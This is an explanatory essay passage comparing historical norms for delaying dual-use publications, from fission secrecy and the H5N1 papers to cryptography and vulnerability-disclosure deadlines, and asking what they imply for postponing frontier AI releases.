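Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus, which releases energy. If it also releases enough of the particles called neutrons, these can split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England to escape Nazi persecution, thought of a chain reaction in 1933, years before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science and suspected that Szilard wanted the patent for money. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms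 he had in mind at the time.

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that scientists in Europe had discovered fission in uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work on it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he considered unlikely, and Szilard by assuming it would happen and preparing for it.

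Their main rival was Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February to say that he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy. The French had good reason to think Fermi would publish first if they waited. When no cable had come after several weeks, they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

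The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi did not want to withhold them but agreed to follow the majority, and asked the journal to delay printing. Once he saw the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible.

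On 31 March Szilard and his friends cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. The journals' records would prove who had made each discovery first, so a physicist could wait without losing priority.

The plan nearly succeeded. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results secret but agreed anyway. John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review* and saw nearly every important American physics paper, also joined. But Joliot refused in early April.

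Joliot's group later recalled several reasons for refusing. Joliot believed in open science, and the French could hardly believe that everyone would keep such an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, it came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community. If others published first, the group might lose the credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. It also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news service had made matters worse by wrongly reporting that the French had only confirmed an earlier American result. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined the plan. In both accounts, Joliot had reason to doubt that the Americans would stay silent. Weart thinks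 the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had proposed it.

A single refusal ended the attempt to postpone publication. The Columbia group asked for its papers to be published, and on 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to their government about it, and a British physicist decided to warn his government.

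### Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but most Americans continued. Szilard withheld a paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. He also suggested a fund to pay young physicists who agreed not to publish, since they would be giving up the chance to establish their reputations. The government left the matter to the scientists. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves, which was the only response Szilard got.

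One of the results they withheld may have mattered a great deal. Anderson and Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons down so that the chain reaction can continue. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, eventually asked him too, and the result went unpublished. German scientists later made their own measurements, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The Columbia paper would have corrected their mistake. Weart thinks that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though nobody can know how the Germans would have used it.

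In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not seen its connection with fission, although Louis Turner at Princeton had just worked it out and withheld his own paper at Szilard's request. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. McMillan and Abelson's mistake is a good argument for pre-publication review, because researchers may miss a danger in their own work that others recognise.

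Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a committee to control publication soon after joining a division of the National Research Council, part of the American academy of sciences. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart places it around the beginning of June. The committee covered every field of military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. Journal editors sent him doubtful papers, he circulated them to the members, and he told the editors whether to publish. A limited number of the author's colleagues could still read a paper the committee held back. Breit told editors that he expected to publish these papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

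The committee had no legal power, yet Smyth reports complete cooperation. The main reason was probably the war. German troops were defeating France as Breit wrote his letters, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Control of the journals also helped, since an author who disagreed had few other places to publish. After a while the committee had little to do, because most American physicists had joined military projects and stopped submitting papers.

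### The plutonium papers

The discovery of plutonium shows how the promise of later credit worked. In January 1941, Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues sent the *Physical Review* a letter about a probable new element, number 94. A second letter in March confirmed it. The journal printed both in April 1946. According to a note printed with the first, Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues (1946), *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium*, the journal received it on 28 January 1941 and the four voluntarily withheld it until the end of the war. Seaborg and McMillan still received recognition after the delay of more than five years, sharing the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951.

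They were also fortunate that no rival published the discovery in the meantime. The date of receipt would still have shown that they were first, but other scientists might have read and cited the rival's paper for years before learning of theirs. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes plutonium as the only fundamental discovery of such importance that scientists have kept secret in this way.

Breit's arrangement had a clear procedure for stopping a paper but left the decision to release one to an editor's judgement. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces correspondence from the spring of 1946, when Tate was preparing to print 18 withheld papers and letters. Their authors were in favour. Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, agreed that more delay would hinder research but worried about the "spy scare hysteria" of the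 time. Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as chairman of the committee on declassifying atomic bomb research, thought Tate had no legal duty to consult anyone but would be prudent to do so. He recommended an official, but the surviving letters don't show whether Tate contacted him.

Secrecy can also alert others to secret research. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes a claim that American silence after a Soviet discovery about fission helped convince the Soviet Union that the Americans were building a bomb. After the war, many scientists who had worked on the bomb opposed further secrecy. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, they argued that Soviet physicists could make the same discoveries, so secrecy would gain only a little time and have serious drawbacks.

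### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different sources. In the early 1970s, new techniques let biologists put it into bacteria, and some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses could escape and infect people. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had already postponed such an experiment after colleagues objected.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* on behalf of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. They asked researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. Szilard, by contrast, had asked physicists to withhold results they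 already had.

Researchers generally observed the letter's request, though any competent laboratory could have ignored it. Its signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped to invent the technique and were among those with the most to gain scientifically from hurrying. Because the request applied to everyone at once, and a meeting was due within months, biologists who waited could expect their rivals to wait too. Defying the request was also risky for American laboratories, because they depended heavily on NIH funding and NIH might soon make compliance a condition of it.

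About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, but a few lawyers and a group of journalists also attended. They agreed to replace the moratorium with graded containment, in which the precautions depend on the estimated risk. Low-risk work required only ordinary good laboratory practice. Riskier work required specially equipped rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments still had to wait. This let biologists resume most of their work without first proving that all of it was harmless.

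NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested the early fears had been too great. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) credits the guidelines with establishing the biosafety framework for much of today's research. It proposes replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and remove some requirements for low-risk work.

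Critics have long objected to how the scientists at Asilomar defined the problem. The organisers focused on laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. This narrow scope made it easier to agree within a few days, but it turned a public question into a technical one that molecular biologists were best qualified to answer. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents reviewed it. The panel let the research proceed with extra safeguards, which suggests that people outside the field could review such research without banning it.

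The omission of weapons was more serious for dual-use research. During the 1970s the Soviet Union was building a secret programme that applied genetic engineering to biological weapons. Containment rules can stop a careful scientist from accidentally releasing a dangerous organism, but they do little to stop a government that wants one.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but has killed around half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two NIH-supported teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

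The US government referred the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. It had no power to stop publication, but both journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to give the details only to scientists who needed them.

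In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and nearly 40 other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on this kind of experiment, which ended up lasting about a year. Neither of the two teams risked losing much credit, because many of the researchers who could have overtaken them had joined the pause and news reports had already publicized their achievement.

The attempt to remove details ended much sooner. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly influenza specialists, favoured full publication after a further delay and thought it impractical to set up a system for sharing the details selectively. At the end of March the advisory board considered revised versions that explained the risks and benefits more clearly, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May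 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had meanwhile required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad, a legal barrier that the American board could not have imposed.

Supporters of publication argued that the findings would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics replied that this benefit was uncertain and that an accident or misuse could start a pandemic. The board's review came very late, after the viruses had been created, several people had read the manuscripts, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. Breit's committee had also worked through the journals, but it had wide agreement about who the enemy was and a plan for sharing papers with trusted colleagues. The H5N1 board had to devise such a plan while the world's press followed the dispute.

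The pause on experiments ended in January 2013, but its organisers said researchers in the United States or with American funding should wait for the government's new conditions.

### American policy moves from papers to experiments

After the H5N1 dispute, American officials focused on reviewing risky projects before they began. New policies in 2012 and 2014 required funders and institutions to identify dual-use research on certain dangerous agents. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017, when a review process for such projects replaced it.

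A policy issued in 2024 combined the previously separate oversight of dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that universities had prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. His order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), described dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes biological agents more harmful, as a potential threat to American lives. It provided for suspending federal funding for such research until a new policy was complete.

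The United States Government (2026) released the replacement, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Projects that might fall into this category go to a single independent review body, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. Scientists have to state in writing whether their work could fall into this category, and the review body may check up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Scientists who answer falsely can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

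The policy is much weaker on publication. It suggests that journals could review papers on potentially dangerous work more strictly than usual, but does not require it. Its ban also exempts purely computational research, even on designing new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. This exempts most work on AI models trained on biological data. The title of Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) indicates that officials will monitor this area instead.

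In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against risky research, welcomes the ban and believes it would cover experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology called the categories too broad and warned that closing down such work would weaken the response to future outbreaks. The society would prefer investment in safer facilities and training. The policy encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar procedures but does not require them to, and a working group is considering wider rules.

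The 2026 policy did not immediately end scientists' uncertainty. According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH had identified as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements, which were due within 120 days. Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that some had been suspended since June 2025. Researchers on those projects had already waited longer than the entire voluntary H5N1 pause, with no guaranteed date for resuming.

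### Mirror life

Biologists have also tried to stop research into creating mirror organisms before anyone could carry it out. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Immune systems often recognise molecules by their shape, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium.

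In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms and published a 299-page technical report on the risks. Several of them had once considered mirror organisms a long-term goal but changed their minds after studying the dangers, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The scientists estimated that the ability to make one was at least a decade away and would need large investments. The danger is a prediction, since nobody has observed a mirror organism, and one would be at a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients.

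Restraint on mirror life was easier at this early stage because no laboratory had a finished organism, a paper awaiting publication or a product to sell, and chemists could continue to develop useful mirror molecules for medicines. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea, but it also reports that preventing it is proving harder than people might expect. A promise not to create mirror life will be harder to keep if the technology becomes cheap.

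The warning influenced policy fairly quickly. Nineteen months later, the United States Government listed the creation of mirror organisms among the research it would not fund. Berg's committee also waited almost two years for federal guidelines, but by then biologists were already using the technique that worried the committee.

### Which conditions does AI share?

The table compares the conditions that made these delays easier with the conditions in AI. "Frontier AI" means the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them.

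| Condition | Fission, 1940 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | H5N1, 2012 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few groups had to agree | Yes | Fairly few | Yes | Yes, but others can follow |
| A main funder could impose conditions | Not at first | Yes, NIH | Yes, NIH | No |
| The participants feared the same danger | Yes, a German bomb | Mostly, accidents | Partly, a pandemic | Partly |
| Waiting mainly cost credit and time | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it also costs revenue |

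AI most resembles these cases in having few leading groups, since only a few companies can build the most capable models. But in early 1939 only two groups were doing the crucial neutron experiment, and they still failed to agree to postpone publication. Agreement among a few leaders also protects the public only while others cannot do the same work. For GPT-2, that protection ended within six months, when two students released a copy. And AI has no equivalent of Tate's journal, because researchers can put papers and models online themselves.

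Funding is a larger difference. NIH could make its grants conditional on following containment rules, and the 2026 policy relies on the same kind of pressure. A company that funds its research from sales and private investment has no grant to lose. Journals can protect a scientist's credit by recording when a paper arrived, but recording when a company finished a model would not replace the income it gave up by waiting.

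War is a more ambiguous condition because it persuaded American physicists both to stop publishing and to build the bomb as fast as they could. Their silence kept information from Germany without slowing their own work. Rivalry between the United States and China could likewise make AI companies more secretive about their methods while they develop new models even faster. The companies also lack the common enemy that united Breit's colleagues, since each would need the cooperation of its main competitors.

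Biologists could also name the experiments they wanted to stop, such as making a mirror bacterium, which is fairly well defined. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that AI researchers could likewise assess risks at the start of a project, but recognise that this is difficult because much AI research develops general capabilities with many possible uses. A company training a general AI model may not know which dangerous abilities the model will have until training ends, when the company has already spent the money and has a product it could sell.

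## How did cryptographers and security researchers settle when to publish?

Cryptographers design and break codes, and computer security researchers look for flaws in software. Both fields produce dual-use research. Cryptographers fought the American government over publication in the 1970s and largely won. Security researchers argued mainly with software companies, and many settled on a rule that sets the publication date in advance.

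### The letter to the engineers

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign governments' communications and protects American ones. It had little competition from universities until the 1970s, when academics developed public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key.

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) planned a symposium that included several papers on the new methods. Joseph Meyer, a member, warned the IEEE in a letter that it and the authors could face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act, which classed some cryptography as a munition. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the IEEE went ahead with the symposium. Professors presented some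 of their students' papers so that their universities would provide legal backing, and the government took no action. The NSA's director denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

The government used its powers over patents. The University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its computer scientists. The Patent Office ordered Davida to keep it secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It didn't tell him why, for how long, or whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After widespread protests, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

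From 1977, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, sent cryptography grant proposals to the NSA for comment but would not accept an objection without reasons. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the widely used RSA encryption method, and suggested that the two researchers seek NSA funding instead. The NSF funded both proposals. Adleman's grant required him to show the NSF any result that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to this condition and negotiated different wording. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

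### The Public Cryptography Study Group

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, created the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had not sought security clearance and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

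Under the scheme they recommended in 1981, authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The NSA would return it promptly with any request for changes, cuts or a delay, and explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or follow the advice.

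Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought it was too hard to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in only two, which it resolved with the authors. This is a good record of cooperation, but it doesn't show how much protection the scheme provided, since an author could choose not to submit a sensitive paper. The NSA also worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through, and that this would become more likely as companies drew more researchers into the field.

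The scheme suited a small field, which Wallerstein described as a few dozen researchers, mostly colleagues, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. As cryptography spread to more companies and countries, the NSA could no longer expect to see every important paper, and authors had little to gain by sending theirs. The agency also could not keep a paper out of circulation once copies existed. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's researchers. John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy, posted it on the internet.

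The dispute then moved from papers to products. In April 1993, the White House announced a voluntary program for encrypted telephones that was also meant to meet the needs of law enforcement (ACM, 1994).

### Was openness right for cryptography?

Publication brought large benefits, as public-key methods now protect online payments, software updates and private messages. British government cryptographers had discovered the main ideas by the mid-1970s but kept them secret until 1997, so the public gained nothing from their work. The academics discovered the same ideas independently, which also suggests that a successful ban in America would have delayed public-key methods rather than prevented them.

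Keeping cryptography research secret would also have harmed security. Wallerstein noted that foreign agents could damage the economy by tampering with computer data, and businesses would need strong encryption to stop them. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences review concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and ultimately weaken American security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

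The NSA's fears had some basis. Criminals and hostile governments use strong encryption too, and outsiders can't count the messages that intelligence agencies have failed to read. The NSA also had reason to want more time, because some of its equipment dated from shortly after the Second World War and it was designing new machines to last until 2030. A published weakness could have done damage for years before the affected machines were replaced.

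Openness worked well here largely because encryption is mainly a form of protection. Experts also trust a cipher only after many people have tried and failed to break it, which they can't do if the design is secret. A discovery that mainly helps attackers would have neither advantage.

### From secrecy to deadlines

Deciding when to publish a software vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit, is harder than deciding when to publish a new cipher. Publishing the flaw shows attackers where to look, but keeping it secret leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it. In 1988, after a self-copying program disrupted much of the early internet, the American government funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, now called the CERT Coordination Center, to help organisations respond to such incidents. Researchers also reported flaws privately to the centre, which passed them on to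 software vendors.

Many researchers complained that vendors ignored flaws as long as nobody else knew about them. From 1993 they could publish the details to everyone at once on the Bugtraq mailing list, a practice called full disclosure. This put pressure on vendors but could leave users without a patch, a software update that repairs a flaw. As a compromise, CERT announced in 2000 that it would normally publish flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch was ready.

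Google's researchers reached a similar position after letting vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software, reported that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Google founded the team in 2014 and gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publication. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, generally allowed 120 days. In 2022 it shortened this to between 30 and 90 days for flaws that vendors had already tried and failed to fix, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022).

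Coordinated vulnerability disclosure now usually has four steps:

1. The finder sends the vendor a private report with enough technical detail to reproduce the flaw. The deadline runs from this date.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw and writes a patch, sometimes with the finder's help.
3. The vendor releases the patch and users install it. This can take a long time when one company supplies a component to another, because the second company has to add the patch to its own product first.
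4. The finder publishes the details, either after the patch or when the deadline expires.

Project Zero has changed its disclosure timing several times. The table draws on Google (2015), Willis (2021), Willis (2025) and Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*.

| Rule in force from | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| February 2015 | Day 90 if there is no patch, or up to 14 days later if the vendor has scheduled one |
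| 2020 | Day 90, whether or not a patch is out, with the same 14-day allowance |
| 2021 | 30 days after a patch that arrives in time, otherwise day 90, with the same allowance |
| July 2025 | As in 2021, but it names the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of its report |
| 13 November 2026 | Day 90, whether or not a patch is out, with no allowance |
| 2 February 2027 | Day 60, on the same terms |
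| 3 January 2028 | Day 30, on the same terms |

The effect of the change from the 2021 rule to the current one depends on how soon the vendor releases a patch. If the patch comes on day 47, details of the flaw become public on day 90, rather than day 77 as under the 2021 rule, so users have longer to install it. If the patch comes on day 83, users have seven days instead of 30. Under the rule planned for 2028, the details would be public before the patch in both cases.

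A flaw that attackers are already exploiting has a shorter deadline of seven days. Google's reason is that attackers compromise more devices and accounts each day such a flaw stays secret and unpatched. Project Zero may also publish early if someone else has revealed the details or the vendor asks it to. By July 2025, it had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in computer processors.

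### Do deadlines speed up patches?

According to Project Zero's records, most vendors meet its deadlines. Between February 2015 and July 2025 it closed 1,927 cases. Vendors fixed the flaw within 90 days in 1,629 cases (85%) and within the extra 14 days in another 238 (12%). Project Zero published the remaining 60 (3%) without a patch. It also reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

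These figures come from Project Zero, which set the deadlines, and they don't include a comparison group. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports at the expense of reports without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from moving staff away from other flaws.

In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and colleagues used records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to estimate how disclosure affected patching. They estimated that it made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects responded faster than companies that kept their code private. The study measured the effect of actual publication, but its results make it plausible that the threat of publication also prompts vendors to release patches.

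Vendors would have to be much faster to meet the new deadlines. In early November, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 closed reports from 2026. Vendors had closed 54 of them within 90 days, but only 36 within 60 days and 19 within 30. These figures somewhat overstate vendors' speed because they leave out reports that were still open. Six of the open reports had passed their deadline, and five of those concerned Google's own Android software or Pixel phones.

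### Does publication help attackers?

Project Zero argued in its earlier guidance that publishing a few unpatched flaws made little difference to attackers. A serious attack usually combines several flaws, and Project Zero typically publishes only one of them. Anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably have found another way in. The patch also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline, which leaves attackers little time to use the flaw.

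Independent evidence is more mixed. In a 2006 study, Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Telang found that attacks on a flaw gradually increased after it was disclosed. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. But when a patch revealed a secret flaw, attacks rose sharply before declining, presumably because attackers learned of the flaw from the patch and targeted people who had not installed it. Withholding the details therefore offers limited protection once a patch is out.

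Both studies are old, and AI has made it easier to turn a patch into an attack. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers need no time to do so. She therefore thinks that the 30 quiet days after a patch gave users a false sense of secrecy. But if AI can quickly turn a patch into an attack, it can probably do the same with a published description of an unpatched flaw. This weakens Project Zero's earlier argument that missed deadlines are fairly harmless, and Project Zero is now planning deadlines that vendors are more likely to miss.

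### The flood of AI-found flaws

The 90-day deadline was based on the assumption that a secret flaw would probably stay secret for a while. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, security expert Himanshu Anand thinks that someone who finds a flaw can no longer expect to be the only person who has spotted it. Google's *Expanding Transparency* gives his view some support, since the company's reward program for outside researchers now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Google doesn't give the proportion of reports that are duplicates, so some of that increase may simply reflect a larger number of reports overall.

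The number of flaws is a problem in itself. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that it can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one. This is a large part of the reason for the new rule, which depends only on the date of the report. Stanley (2026) writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, that the processes of the large open-source projects he works with are "bursting at the seams". He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw an AI model had found, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. Coopersmith (2026) replied that other overloaded maintainers (the people who look after open-source software) seemed to agree.

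Three days after Project Zero announced its change, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for others. The change applies to flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full details, and it will negotiate over software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems.

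The two organisations disagree about severity. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it, so every flaw should have the same deadline. That is reasonable if vendors can fix everything in time. If they can't, a uniform deadline may lead them to fix a minor flaw that is about to become public before a serious one with more time left. Vendors raised this objection when Project Zero consulted them, and also warned that a vendor with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages partly for these reasons.

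Figures from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives security researchers access to models such as Claude Mythos Preview, suggest that vendors can't yet fix flaws as fast as they are found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's public records by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By 2 November the project had produced 37,966 findings. Anthropic had reported about 5,000 confirmed flaws to maintainers, and its records showed 217 of them, or about 4%, as fixed. Many of the reports were recent, so that share should rise, but only 15 fixes had appeared since Garrity's previous analysis in September.

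Some reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had examined 34 and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Checking is slow at Anthropic too, which as of October had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. AI has made finding flaws much faster than checking them, and a shorter deadline would not add reviewers.

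Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, fears that maintainers will "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Many maintainers are volunteers, and a company that can pay for more engineers can meet a 30-day deadline much more easily. Anthropic replies that models can help write patches as well as find flaws, and it promises to send a patch or other remedy with its reports where possible. It has also given maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that had already passed the old deadline. The extension is probably better for users than publishing all those flaws at once, but vendors may take later deadlines less seriously.

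OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) set no deadline for publication by default, because the company expected its models to find more complex flaws that would take longer to fix. OpenAI kept the right to publish when it considered this to be in the public interest.

### Why the norm lasted

Until 2026, people argued mostly about how long the deadline should be and what exceptions to allow. Few wanted to return to indefinite secrecy or immediate publication. One reason is that a deadline sets a default, so a finder doesn't have to justify publishing on day 90, while a vendor that wants longer has to explain why.

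Someone who finds a software flaw knows whom to tell, and the vendor can usually send users a patch over the internet, so delaying publication gives the vendor time to fix the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) caution in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers can't assume their own discoveries can be handled the same way.

A researcher who finds a flaw loses fairly little by waiting to publish it. Vendors commonly credit the first person to report a flaw, so the finder can establish priority through the private report. Szilard hoped in 1939 that journals' records would do the same for physicists. Many vendors also pay a reward, which a researcher who skips the private report may lose. After waiting, the finder can still publish and receive public recognition.

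Finally, the vendor has good reason to believe the finder's threat to publish. The finder already has the details, needs nobody's permission to publish them and usually wants to. Project Zero has carried out the threat often enough, including against some of the industry's largest companies, that vendors expect it.

In computer security, the vendor would often prefer a long delay, and the deadline limits it. An AI developer that has finished a model usually wants to release it soon, so a norm for postponing AI releases would have to guarantee a minimum delay instead. A threat to publish couldn't enforce that delay, because the developer already wants to publish. Someone else would have to penalize early release, and the developer would need a reward for waiting that it could receive before the release, as a security researcher does for being the first to report a flaw.

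## Does postponing a release reduce harm if others can release the same thing?

A software company that learns of a flaw can write a patch before the flaw becomes public. Postponing an AI model also gives defenders time, but another developer may release an equivalent model before they have used that time well. The value of waiting depends on how soon the equivalent appears and what defenders can do before then.

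### Attackers, defenders and fixes

Shevlane and Dafoe note that publishing dual-use research can help both attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the result themselves or learned it from one another, or if they lack the skill or money to apply it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", able to use a result but not to discover it. For example, a state intelligence agency might build its own text generator, and a lone fraudster might be unable to run one. Released weights would then matter most to a criminal group that has a programmer but can't afford to train a model.

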